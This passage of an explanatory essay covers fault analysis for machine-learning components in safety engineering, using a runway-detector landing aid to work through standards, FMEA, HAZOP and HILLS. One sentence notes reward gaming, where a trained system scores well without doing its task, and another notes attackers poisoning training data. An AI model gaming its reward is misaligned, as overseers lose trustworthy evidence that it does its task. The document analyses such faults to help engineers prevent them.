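# Fault analysis of machine-learning components in safety engineering, and the choice between preventing faults and controlling them at run time

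## Faults, errors and failures in a learned component

In safety engineering, fault analysis is the study of how the parts of a system can fail, what harm could result and what could prevent it. Engineers developed it for hardware and later extended it to software. They now have to apply it to learned components, such as a car's pedestrian detector, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Developers can try to prevent faults before the component goes into use. They can also accept that some faults will remain and control the consequences while the system runs. Most real systems need both approaches, and the hard part is deciding how much to rely on each.

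### The runway detector

An aircraft landing aid is a useful example because it is small enough to follow from end to end. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes one with three stages. First, a neural network draws a rectangle, called the bounding box, around the runway in a camera image. Software crops the image to that box, and a second stage marks key points in the crop, typically the four corners of the runway. The last stage computes the aircraft's position and orientation from those points, and can use plain geometry with no learning.

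The designers also define the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system has to work. It covers the approach from 6,000 metres to 280 metres before the runway threshold. The aircraft stays within 3 degrees of the runway line on either side and descends at 1.8 to 5.2 degrees. The weather is good, and the threshold has the usual striped markings.

Suppose that every training image came from one flight simulator. The set lacks the textures and lighting of most real airports, and this gap is the fault. On an approach to an airport that looks different, the detector puts its box too far to the left and cuts off a corner of the runway, which is an error. The second stage misplaces that corner because its crop does not contain it, and the geometric calculation then gives a wrong position for the aircraft. This is the failure, because the rest of the aircraft needs a correct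 position from the vision system. An autopilot that follows the wrong position will bring the aircraft down beside the runway line. This is the hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm under some external conditions. Whether it does depends on the terrain, the visibility and how soon the crew notices.

There is some evidence for the first link. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors with the same design and settings, varying only the source of the training images. Five were trained on a single source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all five sources. The detector trained only on X-Plane, a flight simulator, did well on X-Plane test images and poorly on images from the other four sources. Since the detectors differed only in their training data, the data must be the cause. The test images were also synthetic, so the comparison doesn't show how such a detector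 would perform on footage from a real landing.

### What the words mean

The vocabulary of faults, errors and failures comes from a committee on fault-tolerant computing that began work in 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), presents the mature version. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

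A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it. The gap in the runway images has no effect on an approach that looks like the simulator. An error may also never cause a failure, because redundancy in the system may absorb it or a new value may overwrite the wrong one before anything uses it. In the landing system, the box from the next camera frame replaces the bad one a moment later, and if the new box is right, the error may have no visible effect outside the system.

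Whether a misplaced box is a fault, an error or a failure depends on where the analyst draws the system boundary. If the boundary encloses only the detector, the misplaced box is a failure, because boxes are the only service the detector delivers. If it encloses the whole vision system, the box is an internal state and therefore an error, and the failure occurs only when the last stage outputs the wrong position. The autopilot then receives that position as an external fault. Avižienis and colleagues intend this chain to repeat from component to system to larger system, with each failure becoming a fault one level up. The term "failure" is therefore ambiguous unless the analyst names the system that failed.

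Other communities use these terms differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that the terms have no consistent meaning across standards, and adopts the definitions in ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a software engineering vocabulary. In those definitions, an error can be a human action, and a fault is the result of that error in the software. The error therefore comes before the fault, the reverse of the order above.

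### Kinds of fault, and the standards that cover them

A cosmic ray that flips a bit in the memory of the computer running the detector causes a random hardware fault, which can happen even if the design is sound. A programmer who swaps two coordinates in the cropping code creates a systematic fault, which takes effect whenever the same conditions recur. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) uses the established definition of a systematic failure, one with a definite cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing, procedures or similar factors can eliminate. The detector can also miss the runway because low sun washes out the threshold markings, even though the hardware and code are working correctly. Automotive engineers use the term functional insufficiency for a weakness in specification or performance that can cause a hazard in this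 way, without anything having broken.

The gap in the training images fits two of these classes. It is systematic because it has a definite cause and only a change to the design (more images, then retraining) will remove it. It is also a functional insufficiency, because the resulting detector works as its developers built it but performs badly in some conditions. The clearest solution is probably to call the gap the fault and the weak performance it causes in the trained network the functional insufficiency.

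The division matters because standards have been built around it. ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by "malfunctioning behaviour". Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, pointed out that this definition excludes dangers that arise when no part has malfunctioned, such as a driver trusting the automatic steering too much and no longer watching the road. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to machine learning. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), it covers output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses ahead of a full standard, and ISO already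 lists it for revision.

| Document | Applies to | Random hardware faults | Systematic faults | Functional insufficiencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles | Yes | Yes | No |
| ISO 21448 | Intended functions of road vehicles | No | No | Yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | AI elements in series-production road vehicles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | AI in or around safety functions, in any industry | Yes | Yes | In part, with a pointer to ISO 21448 |

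The three automotive documents are meant for use together, as *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) stresses, and a single product can fall under several at once. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) shows where the line runs. The trained model and the AI system as a whole come under ISO/PAS 8800. A pre-processing step without any AI in it stays under ISO 26262 even when it sits inside the AI system. If the landing aid were a lane-keeping aid, its cropping code would face one document and its detector another. (An aircraft is outside all three. The reasoning carries over to the runway; the legal force does not.)

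In the ISO/PAS 8800 cause-and-effect chain, as quoted in *Output Type Before Quality* (2026), a triggering condition activates a fault or a functional insufficiency, which results in an AI error that can propagate through the AI system. This is close to the 2004 chain, but it includes functional insufficiencies as well as faults as possible sources of error.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. If this is right, a developer can follow ISO/PAS 8800 faithfully and still not know how good the detector has to be.

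### Where learned components strain the scheme

Defining a failure requires a definition of correct service, which a specification provides for most software. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can specify a component's behaviour completely and check each refinement against the specification. Salay and colleagues observe that in a learned component, a training set replaces the specification and is inherently incomplete. They add that some tasks may be impossible to specify at all. For example, nobody can write down necessary and sufficient conditions for being a pedestrian, although partial rules help, such as treating a detection more than nine feet tall as probably false. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. Safety then depends on a smoothness assumption, roughly that an input between two training examples should get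 a response between theirs.

The runway data show that the same detection can be an error under one definition of the target and correct under another. Most large airports have several runways, so Bougacha and colleagues had to decide which of those visible in an image should count. They chose the ones whose approach cone contains the aircraft, and put those slightly outside the limits into a separate class. They then scored a detector trained on both classes, using average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with missed runways and with false boxes. The same set of boxes scored 0.63 when only the runways inside the cone counted as targets, and 0.69 when the near-boundary ones counted too.

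Avižienis and colleagues define failure against the system's function, not the written description of that function, and they concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable". Such disputes are limited to unusual cases in conventional software, but they arise early and often with a learned component.

A second difficulty is locating the fault. An engineer can eventually trace a fault in the cropping code to a line and rewrite it, but the detector's behaviour depends on a large set of numerical weights, and no single weight is the mistake. Salay and colleagues reviewed the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 lists for individual software units and judged that about 40 per cent do not apply to learned components. The rule against using one variable name for several purposes, for instance, has no equivalent in a neural network. Training can also produce a different network from the same data.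 Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that fine-tuning a finished model changes its weights and makes earlier proofs about it obsolete.

The word "hypothesized" in the old definition of a fault is apt, because it is a hypothesis that a gap in the images caused the bad box. A comparison like the one with eleven detectors can support that hypothesis.

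Finally, developers expect a learned component to be wrong some of the time. The National Academies list several reasons: images are ambiguous at a distance or in fog, training data have gaps and wrong labels, and learning methods favour common cases at the expense of rare ones. Networks also pick up accidental regularities, as when a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. In ordinary software, a single wrong output is good evidence of a defect that someone can find and repair. A single wrong box from the runway detector is much weaker evidence, since it may fall within the error rate that the developers knew about and accepted. That rate is only an estimate, and the rate in service may differ.

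### Is there only one way to fail?

Salay and colleagues argue that learned components do not need a failure analysis of their own. They grant that machine learning has special faults, in the training set, the learning algorithm or the layout of the network. They dismiss some apparent examples, such as a neuron that changes its connections at random during operation, which they consider an ordinary software fault. But they say that any fault of the special kind can only raise the component's error rate, and that this amounts to one type of failure, "an incorrect output for some input". Most conventional software fails in the same way, so they conclude that the existing rules for failure analysis apply and that engineers instead need better tools for finding the special faults.

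This seems right as a claim about mechanism, and it is useful because engineers don't have to look for failures peculiar to neural networks. According to the paper, even reward gaming, where a system trained by trial and error learns to score well without doing its task, comes from a fault in the reward.

The error rate is much too coarse a guide to consequences, partly because it does not reflect the size of each error. One of the detectors that Bougacha and colleagues trained scored 0.97 on runways inside the ODD when a box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. When the threshold was three quarters, the same detector scored 0.81. Many of its boxes were therefore only roughly right, and whether they count as incorrect outputs depends on how much misplacement the later stages can tolerate.

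The duration of errors weakens the argument even more. The approach covers 5,720 metres, which takes an airliner about 80 seconds. One bad frame may do no harm, but successive frames show the same runway in the same light, so a fault that spoils one frame will plausibly spoil many in a row. Two detectors could have the same error rate over a test set, even if one's errors were scattered across all airports and the other's were concentrated at three. The second detector would put passengers landing at those three airports at greater risk.

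Errors also differ in how they appear to the next stage of the system. If the detector draws no box, the next stage may detect that something is missing. A neat, confident box around the parallel runway gives no such hint, and the aircraft may line up with the wrong runway. This case is hardly contrived, since Bougacha and colleagues report that 80 per cent of commercial air traffic is at airports with two or more runways. The older taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues already allows for these distinctions, sorting failures by whether the content or the timing is wrong, whether the system signals the failure, whether all users perceive it alike, and how severe the consequences are. Defining failure as a wrong output for some input covers only part of that scheme and leaves out a correct box that arrives two seconds late, though one could attribute the lateness to the computer rather than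 the learned model. ISO/PAS 8800 supports the finer division, at least to the extent that it has a clause on classifying errors by their impact on safety.

It is fair to conclude that learned components add no new kind of failure, but calling a failure "wrong output" only begins the analysis. An engineer still has to determine how wrong the output is, how long it stays wrong, and whether anything downstream can detect that it is wrong.

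### Before use, during use, after an incident

Measures against faults, errors and failures differ in when they act. A proactive measure prevents or removes a fault before the component goes into use. A reactive measure acts on an error while the system is running. A field correction changes a system already in service, after an incident or after someone discovers a fault.

These match older categories fairly well. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish fault prevention (keeping faults from getting in), fault removal (finding and correcting them), fault tolerance (avoiding failure although faults are present) and fault forecasting. Proactive measures comprise prevention and removal during development. For the runway detector, prevention included correcting the runway corners used for labels. The public database that Bougacha and colleagues started from was often a few metres off, enough to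 make a label unusable, so they recomputed the corners separately for each image source. Removal would mean exposing the gap by testing on images from a second simulator, then retraining.

Reactive measures correspond to fault tolerance, which means detecting an error and recovering from it. For example, a check could discard any box far from the one in the previous frame. Field correction is fault removal during use. In the 2004 scheme, it differs from tolerance because it needs an outside agent, such as a technician or a remote software update. It can also happen in stages, as when an operator first bars the system from one airport and then installs a retrained network months later. Forecasting has no counterpart among the three because it estimates how many faults remain and what they might do, without changing the system.

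A run-time monitor is a mechanism that checks the component during operation and rejects what it classifies as unsafe. It is reactive rather than proactive, even though engineers design it long before the first flight, because it acts on errors as they occur and leaves the fault in the detector. The monitor is also a component with faults of its own. It can raise a false alarm or fail to raise one when it should, so engineers have to apply proactive measures to it as well.

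A limit on use is harder to classify. The landing system's ODD admits only good weather, partly because some of the image sources cannot render night or storms. Setting that limit in advance is proactive, and in a sense it removes a fault without changing the network, because missing night images are a gap only for a system that has to land at night. But the network can still detect runways outside its limits. The detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained only on runways inside the approach cone found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways just outside it, and nothing in its output marks those detections as outside the intended conditions of use.

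Someone or something therefore has to enforce the limit in operation. This may be a pilot with a rule book, or a detector that checks the conditions and stops the system from running outside them, as the National Academies describe for a driving system restricted to motorways by day in good weather. Such enforcement is reactive, even though the limit was a design decision. If a fog detector is itself a learned component, it will sometimes be wrong as well.

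## Listing what can go wrong with FMEA and HAZOP

Before engineers can choose between preventing a fault and controlling its effects, they need a list of what could go wrong. They usually make one with two procedures that were in use long before they were applied to machine learning. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through the parts of a product, or the steps of a process, and writes down how each could fail. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies a fixed set of prompt words to each function or flow in a system to look for departures from the design. Both procedures depend heavily on the team's knowledge, which is incomplete for machine learning because no one on the team fully understands how a trained network works.

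### How a team fills in an FMEA

The team first chooses a subject and divides it into items. In a design FMEA, the items are parts of the product, such as the runway detector or the cropping code. In a process FMEA, they are the steps in making the product. The team states what each item should do and lists its failure modes, which are the ways it could fail to do it. For each failure mode, the team records the effect on the larger system, the likely causes and the controls already in place.

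The team then gives each failure three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity rates how serious the effect is, and occurrence rates how often the failure is likely to happen. Detection rates the chance that the existing controls will miss it, so a high detection score means poor detection. Finally, the team proposes actions and names a person responsible for each.

FMEA can take modest effort. Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, describe teams of three to six people in a Finnish children's hospital who spent two to four hours on each process. The teams discussed every score until all agreed, and listed 59 failure modes across eight processes.

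The table below shows two rows for the runway detector, written as columns to fit the page. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Column | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Item and function | Detector: draw a box around the runway the aircraft is approaching | Detector: draw a box around the runway the aircraft is approaching |
| Failure mode | Confident box around the parallel runway | No box for several seconds |
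| Effect | The vision system gives a position relative to the wrong runway, and the autopilot lines up with it | The vision system gives no position, and the crew has to land by hand or go around |
| Severity | 9 | 6 |
| Cause | Few training images from airports with parallel runways | Few training images with low sun on the threshold markings |
| Occurrence | 4 | 6 |
| Current control | Tests on held-out images, few of them with parallel runways | Tests on held-out images, few of them with low sun |
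| Detection | 6 | 6 |
| Severity × occurrence × detection | 216 | 216 |
| Action | Add images of parallel runways; compare each box with the runway selected for landing | Add low-sun images; bar approaches into low sun until a retest |
| Owner | Training-data lead; systems engineer | Training-data lead; flight operations |

In these rows, the system boundary surrounds the detector, so a misplaced box counts as a failure. The cause column lists the fault, and the effect column lists what happens one level up. The action column is the first written record of the choice between prevention and run-time control. The first row lists both a proactive measure, adding images, and a reactive one, comparing each box with the selected runway.

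The FMEA occurrence score is hard to assign for a learned component. A gap in the training images exists from the day of training but stays dormant until an aircraft flies the kind of landing approach that activates it. An accurate score would therefore have to combine how likely the gap is to exist with how often aircraft meet the conditions it affects, which depends on the airports the operator serves.

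An FMEA is also not designed to trace long causal chains. *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025), a paper on fault diagnosis in factories, describes the method as oriented towards comprehensive coverage instead. For example, the first row stops at "few training images" and does not explain why nobody collected more. Other methods trace causes further back.

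### Why the scores should not be multiplied

The product of the three scores is the risk priority number (RPN), which is 216 for both the first row (9 × 4 × 6) and the second (6 × 6 × 6). A team working down a list sorted by RPN would treat lining up with the wrong runway as no more urgent than losing a position that the crew can see is missing. Thirteen combinations of scores give an RPN of 216, with severities from 3 to 9.

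*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains why multiplying the scores is unsound. The scores are ordinal, which means that they rank things without fixing the distances between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying it by another ordinal score has no definite meaning. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 distinct products, leaving 88 per cent of the range from 1 to 1,000 empty.

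Small changes in the ratings also affect the RPN unevenly. In the first runway row, one more point of severity adds 24 to the RPN, while one more point of occurrence adds 54. Choosing 5 instead of 4 for occurrence therefore changes the result more than a one-point increase in severity, even if that increase depends on whether people would die.

Automotive practice has largely moved away from the RPN. An earlier edition of the FMEA standard from SAE International, the engineers' association, played down the use of an RPN threshold as the main trigger for action. In 2019 the American and German car-industry bodies AIAG and VDA published a handbook that replaced the RPN with an Action Priority of high, medium or low. In their slides on the change, AIAG and VDA (2019) object that the RPN weights its three factors equally and that different combinations of those factors can produce the same number.

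According to the software vendor PTC, the Action Priority uses the same three scores but gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. The wrong-runway row should therefore rank higher. If the priority is high, the team must either recommend an action or write down why the current controls are acceptable, as Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)* explains. If the team takes no action, the priority stays the same, as AIAG (2020) clarified in a correction to the handbook.

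SAE International's *J1739* (2021) also introduced the Action Priority, along with a supplementary analysis of monitoring and system response that has its own ratings for frequency and monitoring. This analysis is useful for the runway detector because it can capture a difference that the detection score in the table misses. That score rates tests before release and is the same in both rows, but during a landing the missing box is much easier to notice than the wrong one.

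### The training pipeline as the process under analysis

In both runway rows, the cause is a gap in the training images. To find out how such gaps arise and how to prevent them, a team has to examine how the network is built. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues at Torc Robotics, a developer of self-driving vehicles, and TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, adapted the process FMEA for this purpose in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, presented in June 2025. They divide machine-learning development into eleven steps and list three to six possible failures for each step, with a known good practice to counter each failure. The table gives one shortened entry per step.

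| Step | A failure on the list | The practice against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The request leaves out data the task needs | Define the problem clearly and align the request with it |
| 2. Collect data | The collected data are incomplete | Sample a wide range of situations, including rare events |
| 3. Ingest data | Delays leave the model with outdated information | Check the data for integrity, accuracy and completeness |
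| 4. Validate data | Anomalies go unnoticed | Check automatically for outliers, missing values and duplicates |
| 5. Preprocess data | Wrong scaling distorts relationships in the data | Automate feature engineering |
| 6. Train model | The model fits its training data too closely or too loosely | Compare performance across different subsets of the data |
| 7. Tune model | The tuned model does not generalise | Evaluate it on a separate validation set |
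| 8. Analyse model | The team relies on a single metric | Use a range of metrics |
| 9. Deploy model | Nobody can undo a bad release | Build in a rollback to a known earlier version |
| 10. Validate model | The test set derives from other data already in use | Collect an independent test set |
| 11. Analyse feedback | Performance drifts unnoticed | Monitor for drift and set safety performance indicators |

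In this scheme, the gap in the runway images enters at step 1 if the request for images specifies only one flight simulator. It could still go undetected at step 10 if the test images come from the same simulator, because the detector would then score well on them. A team using this list would have two chances to catch the problem, neither of which requires understanding the network's weights.

Schmitt and colleagues also provide a template with the step, failure mode, causes and current best practice already filled in. Guide words help to sort the causes. In the preprocessing step, for example, "missing" covers poor handling of missing values, "incorrect" covers wrong scaling, and "too little" covers inadequate feature engineering (turning raw data into quantities a model can use). A development team has to supply the effect on the higher-level system, the severity, occurrence and detection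 scores, the actions and the owners. The template keeps a column for the RPN, although the 2019 handbook, which the paper cites in a later edition, had dropped it.

Some of the pairings are weak. The practice listed against choosing the wrong learning algorithm is to tune the algorithm's settings, which will not help if the algorithm is unsuitable. The practice listed against inadequate feature engineering is to document the transformations, which makes the mistake easier to find later but does not prevent it. A check for accuracy will not catch the delayed data in step 3, because old data can still be accurate.

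The order of the last steps also needs care, because deployment comes before validation. This may suit a company that runs new software on test vehicles with a safety driver. For a landing aid, "deploy" could only mean installing the network on the target computer for trials, with validation complete before any passenger flight. Schmitt and colleagues partly address this by requiring the model to meet performance thresholds before deployment. They also advise against letting the model keep learning in operation, because its behaviour could change after the tests.

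Schmitt and colleagues suggest that engineers could also return to the list after an incident, look for a step that someone had handled badly, and add a row if the cause was missing. The template would then grow with experience, as FMEAs do in manufacturing. Until then, it contains mostly what machine-learning engineers already know. Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it helps to apply these practices systematically beforehand, whereas developers now tend to try them one at a time when a model underperforms.

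### HAZOP and its guide words

An FMEA team has to think of the failure modes itself, and people think most easily of failures they have seen. HAZOP gives them more help. It came out of the chemical industry in the 1970s, and Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe it in four steps:

1. The organisers set the scope and bring together specialists who know how people design, operate and maintain the system.
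2. The team divides the system into nodes, each of which stands for a function, and maps the flows between them.
3. For each node, the team combines an attribute (the rate of a flow, say) with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "other than", "early" and "late". Each combination describes a possible deviation from the design.
4. Where a deviation could do harm, the team writes down the hazard, its causes and possible mitigations.

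For the landing system, a team might apply the guide words to the flow of boxes from the detector to the cropping software. "No" means a missing box. "More" means two boxes, one around each parallel runway. "Part of" means a box that cuts off a corner, and "other than" means a box around a taxiway. "Late" means a box that was correct for an earlier frame, but the aircraft has since moved. A team that thought only about the detector's error rate could easily miss late boxes, because each one is correct for its own frame.

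HAZOP assumes that a problem can arise only through a deviation from the intended design. This assumption causes trouble for a learned component because the intended output is often unspecified. A chemical plant has an intended flow rate, but nobody has written down the correct bounding box for every possible view of a runway. The guide words work well on the connections around the component, where engineers can specify format, timing and number, but they help less with the central question of whether a box is in the right place.

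### HILLS: three levels for a system with a learned component

Qi and colleagues extended HAZOP to learned components with HILLS, which divides the system into three levels and runs a HAZOP on each. The system level covers hardware, software and learned components as functions of the whole machine. The lifecycle level covers producing the model, such as data collection and labelling. The inner level covers the model's own structure. In a network of up to five layers, each layer is a node; in a larger one, analysts group layers into functional blocks.

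Their case is an underwater vehicle that has to find a dock and enter it without a human pilot. Its cameras feed YOLO, a widely used neural network for detecting objects, and the vehicle plans its path from the result. These are some of the entries, slightly shortened:

| Level | Node | Deviation | Hazard or latent hazard | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data flow from camera to classifier | No action | Erratic trajectory | Sensor data briefly missing | Acoustic guidance as a second source |
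| Lifecycle | Labelling | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | People make labelling mistakes | Sanity check of the labels |
| Lifecycle | Data preprocessing | Part of data cleaning | Incorrect data ranges | Incomplete cleaning | Consistency check on values |
| Inner | Feature extraction | Wrong extraction | Lost image information | Unsuitable settings in a pooling layer, which condenses the image | A different type of pooling |

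Only the first entry is a hazard in the ordinary sense, since a vehicle on an erratic course can hit something. Qi and colleagues call the dangers at the two lower levels, such as a wrong label, latent hazards because they can do harm only through the system level. The term is close to the older idea of a dormant fault, though it also covers consequences such as low accuracy.

Several guide words needed new meanings. "Less", which might mean too little water in a chemical plant, means too little data at the lifecycle level of HILLS. "Part of" now means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. Qi and colleagues also added "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for interference by an attacker, such as someone adding harmful images to the training set).

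The lifecycle level is the most useful addition. A system-level HAZOP of the underwater vehicle can identify "misclassification" as a cause but has no node for the labelling work that produced the error. The inner level is less convincing. Its mitigations include general advice for building networks, such as using deeper layers and a more suitable learning rate, which engineers would follow whenever accuracy was poor. HILLS at least allows a team to stop before that level if measures at higher levels have dealt with every hazard.

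Linking the three lists was the hardest part. One proposal is to match guide words. If "no action" appears at the system level and "no localisation" at the lifecycle level, the shared "no" is a reason for the team to look for a causal connection. Qi and colleagues concede that this works only when experts happen to choose the same word, and that choosing guide words is "quite subjective". The direction of the link is also unclear, because they explain system hazards by mistakes in the lifecycle, as one would expect, but their rule for shared guide words treats the higher-level deviation as the likely cause of the lower-level one.

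Qi and colleagues also propose a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. It could show, for example, how much checking the origin of training data lowers the chance of a poisoned model. But experts would have to supply the probabilities, and those in the published example are only illustrative. Qi and colleagues leave the network's practical use as an open challenge.

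### Starting from the known weaknesses of neural networks

A team can start with the known weaknesses of the technology and ask what each could lead to, instead of going through a system item by item. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) does this for camera-based perception in cars that drive themselves at least part of the time. It considers five weaknesses: poor generalisation to new conditions, heavy demand for computing power, lack of explainability, implausible outputs (such as a pedestrian floating in the air) and lack of robustness to small changes in the input.

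They used two procedures from automotive standards instead of FMEA or HAZOP. The first, the hazard analysis and risk assessment of ISO 26262, rates a hazardous event by its severity, how often the vehicle is exposed to the relevant situation, and whether the driver could still control the event. These ratings determine how rigorous development must be. The second, from the automotive cybersecurity standard, rates a threat by its impact and how feasible an attack would be.

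Pavlitska and colleagues rated poor generalisation and lack of robustness as high risks in every attack scenario they assessed. They rated slow perception caused by rapidly changing scenes as a medium risk, and were willing to accept delays in passing on the output as long as someone monitored the delays. They considered implausible outputs more important for security than for safety, partly because a driver might regain control in time. They judged that lack of explainability was not a direct hazard, though it can hide other failures from the people who have to find them.

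The effects in the two runway rows differ largely in whether the crew can recognise the failure and take over. An FMEA team has to include that in the severity rating, while the automotive method gives it a separate controllability rating. However, "poor generalisation" is too broad to fix. It covers the missing airports, the low sun and many other gaps, so an engineer would still need a list of specific causes before ordering new images.

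Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they assigned the risk levels by their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts. The ranking is plausible, but another group could reach a different one from the same material.

### Two objections

Heidy Khlaaf criticizes the use of FMEA on learned components in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, which appeared in March 2023 and again in June 2026. She argues that people in AI have borrowed a hardware technique without noticing what it assumes. FMEA suits components that fail at random and at measurable rates, whereas software failures are systematic. She argues that counting them as if they were random is technically infeasible and draws attention away from the design problems that cause them. FMEA also examines components one by one, so it misses failures that emerge from their interaction.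 Khlaaf recommends system-level risk assessment instead, with FMEA at most a part of it.

The occurrence score for the runway detector supports her argument. A team has no measured failure rate for "few images of parallel runways", so a score between 1 and 10 is a guess that looks like a measurement. Her point about interaction also applies to the detector. It could place its box within tolerance, and the second stage could tolerate a slightly wrong crop, but the combination could still fail. Neither component's FMEA would have a row for that failure.

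Much of this criticism does not apply to a process FMEA, which deals with steps that people carry out, such as writing a data request or splitting off a test set. Mistakes in those steps are systematic, and listing them is useful even if nobody can assign a failure rate to any entry. Schmitt and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC TR 5469 mentions FMEA at the process level, though with little guidance on how to do it. Khlaaf accepts that rigorous development helps to reduce risk, but warns that it cannot be enough for a learned component, because the design of a model determines how it learns and not what it learns. A team could carry out all eleven steps well and still get a network that has learned to look for the wrong thing.

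The second objection comes from a group that tried something very similar. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes the work of a French group of specialists from companies including Airbus, Thales and Renault. They set out to examine every engineering choice in building a learned component, from the specification to the initial values of the network's weights. For each choice, the group would identify the faults it could introduce, work out how they would affect the system and define measures against them. A simple example of a fault was starting training with every weight at zero.

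The group could list the faults, but Delseny and colleagues write that finding their effect on system safety was "intractable in practice" because the training phase is too opaque and complex. They instead asked how each engineering choice affected intermediate properties such as robustness and explainability. They say little about how they tried to trace the effects, and they limited the work to models that finish learning before they enter service. Still, the group had plenty of experience in certification and good reason to want the original plan to work.

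This is a problem for the process FMEA too, because severity depends on the effect. Schmitt and colleagues leave the user to fill in the column for effects on the higher-level system, and the user then faces the same difficulty. A mistake in scaling the images, for example, may make no difference, or it may cause the detector to miss every runway in snow.

The two kinds of FMEA can partly make up for each other. An analysis of the detector gives the severity of a box around the wrong runway, whatever caused it, and an analysis of the training pipeline lists mistakes that might cause it. Neither shows how much a particular mistake raises the chance of a particular failure, but an experiment sometimes can. The comparison of eleven runway detectors did so for images from a single source, but it required a training run for every variant, which is practical for a few suspected faults but not for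 the whole list. A team without such results would do better to use the process FMEA as a checklist and leave its severity column empty than to fill it with guesses.

### Do the lists match what goes wrong?

There is little evidence on whether these methods find the faults that matter, and the best of it comes from hospitals. Shebl and colleagues studied two teams in one English hospital trust that each carried out an FMEA on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers compared the results with incidents staff had reported over the previous three years. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine involved a missed dose, the most common kind of incident in the records, and neither team had thought of it.

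The teams' scores matched the incident reports less closely than their lists of failures did. The teams expected most failures to recur at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The one failure that the teams expected every three or four days was "rare" according to the incident record. The teams also expected much more severe harm than staff had reported.

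Twenty-two incidents is a small sample, and staff do not report everything, so the teams may have been right about some failures that never reached the database. The teams were also asked to imagine what a failure could do, while the reports described what it had done. But under-reporting cannot explain why the teams overlooked missed doses. This result is worrying for anyone using FMEA on a neural network, because the teams overlooked these failures even in a familiar routine that they could watch on any ward.

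Agreement between teams is harder to judge from this work, because the Finnish teams discussed each score until they reached consensus and recorded no individual scores. Färlin-Helin and colleagues also note that studies of FMEA usually recommend corrective actions but seldom report whether failures became less frequent afterwards. Their own teams planned 52 actions. Even at that scale, seven of the 19 processes that staff proposed for analysis dropped out because the participants lacked time.

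There seems to be no comparable study for learned components. Schmitt and colleagues leave a demonstration of the ML FMEA to future work. The underwater-vehicle tables show that HILLS can produce entries, but those entries were not checked against failures of the vehicle. A test would not be hard to set up. Researchers could plant known faults in a training pipeline, such as a missing image source or a batch of shifted labels, give the documentation to several independent teams, and count how many faults each team lists and how much the lists overlap.

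## Tracing hazards back to their causes

In an FMEA or a HAZOP, a team starts from a part or a function and works forward to the harm it could do. Analysts can also start from the harm and work backward. For the landing system, they would start with an aircraft coming down beside the runway and look for everything that could cause it, including cases in which every part works as its designers intended. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) and fault tree analysis are two established methods for this. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) adapts the idea to learned components and marks the points where preventive and run-time measures can interrupt the chain of causes.

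### STPA: from losses to constraints

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA from a theory that treats safety as a problem of control. Someone or something has to keep an aircraft or a reactor within safe limits, and an accident happens when that control is inadequate. A broken part is only one possible reason for inadequate control. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes STPA in four steps, following the handbook by Leveson and John Thomas.

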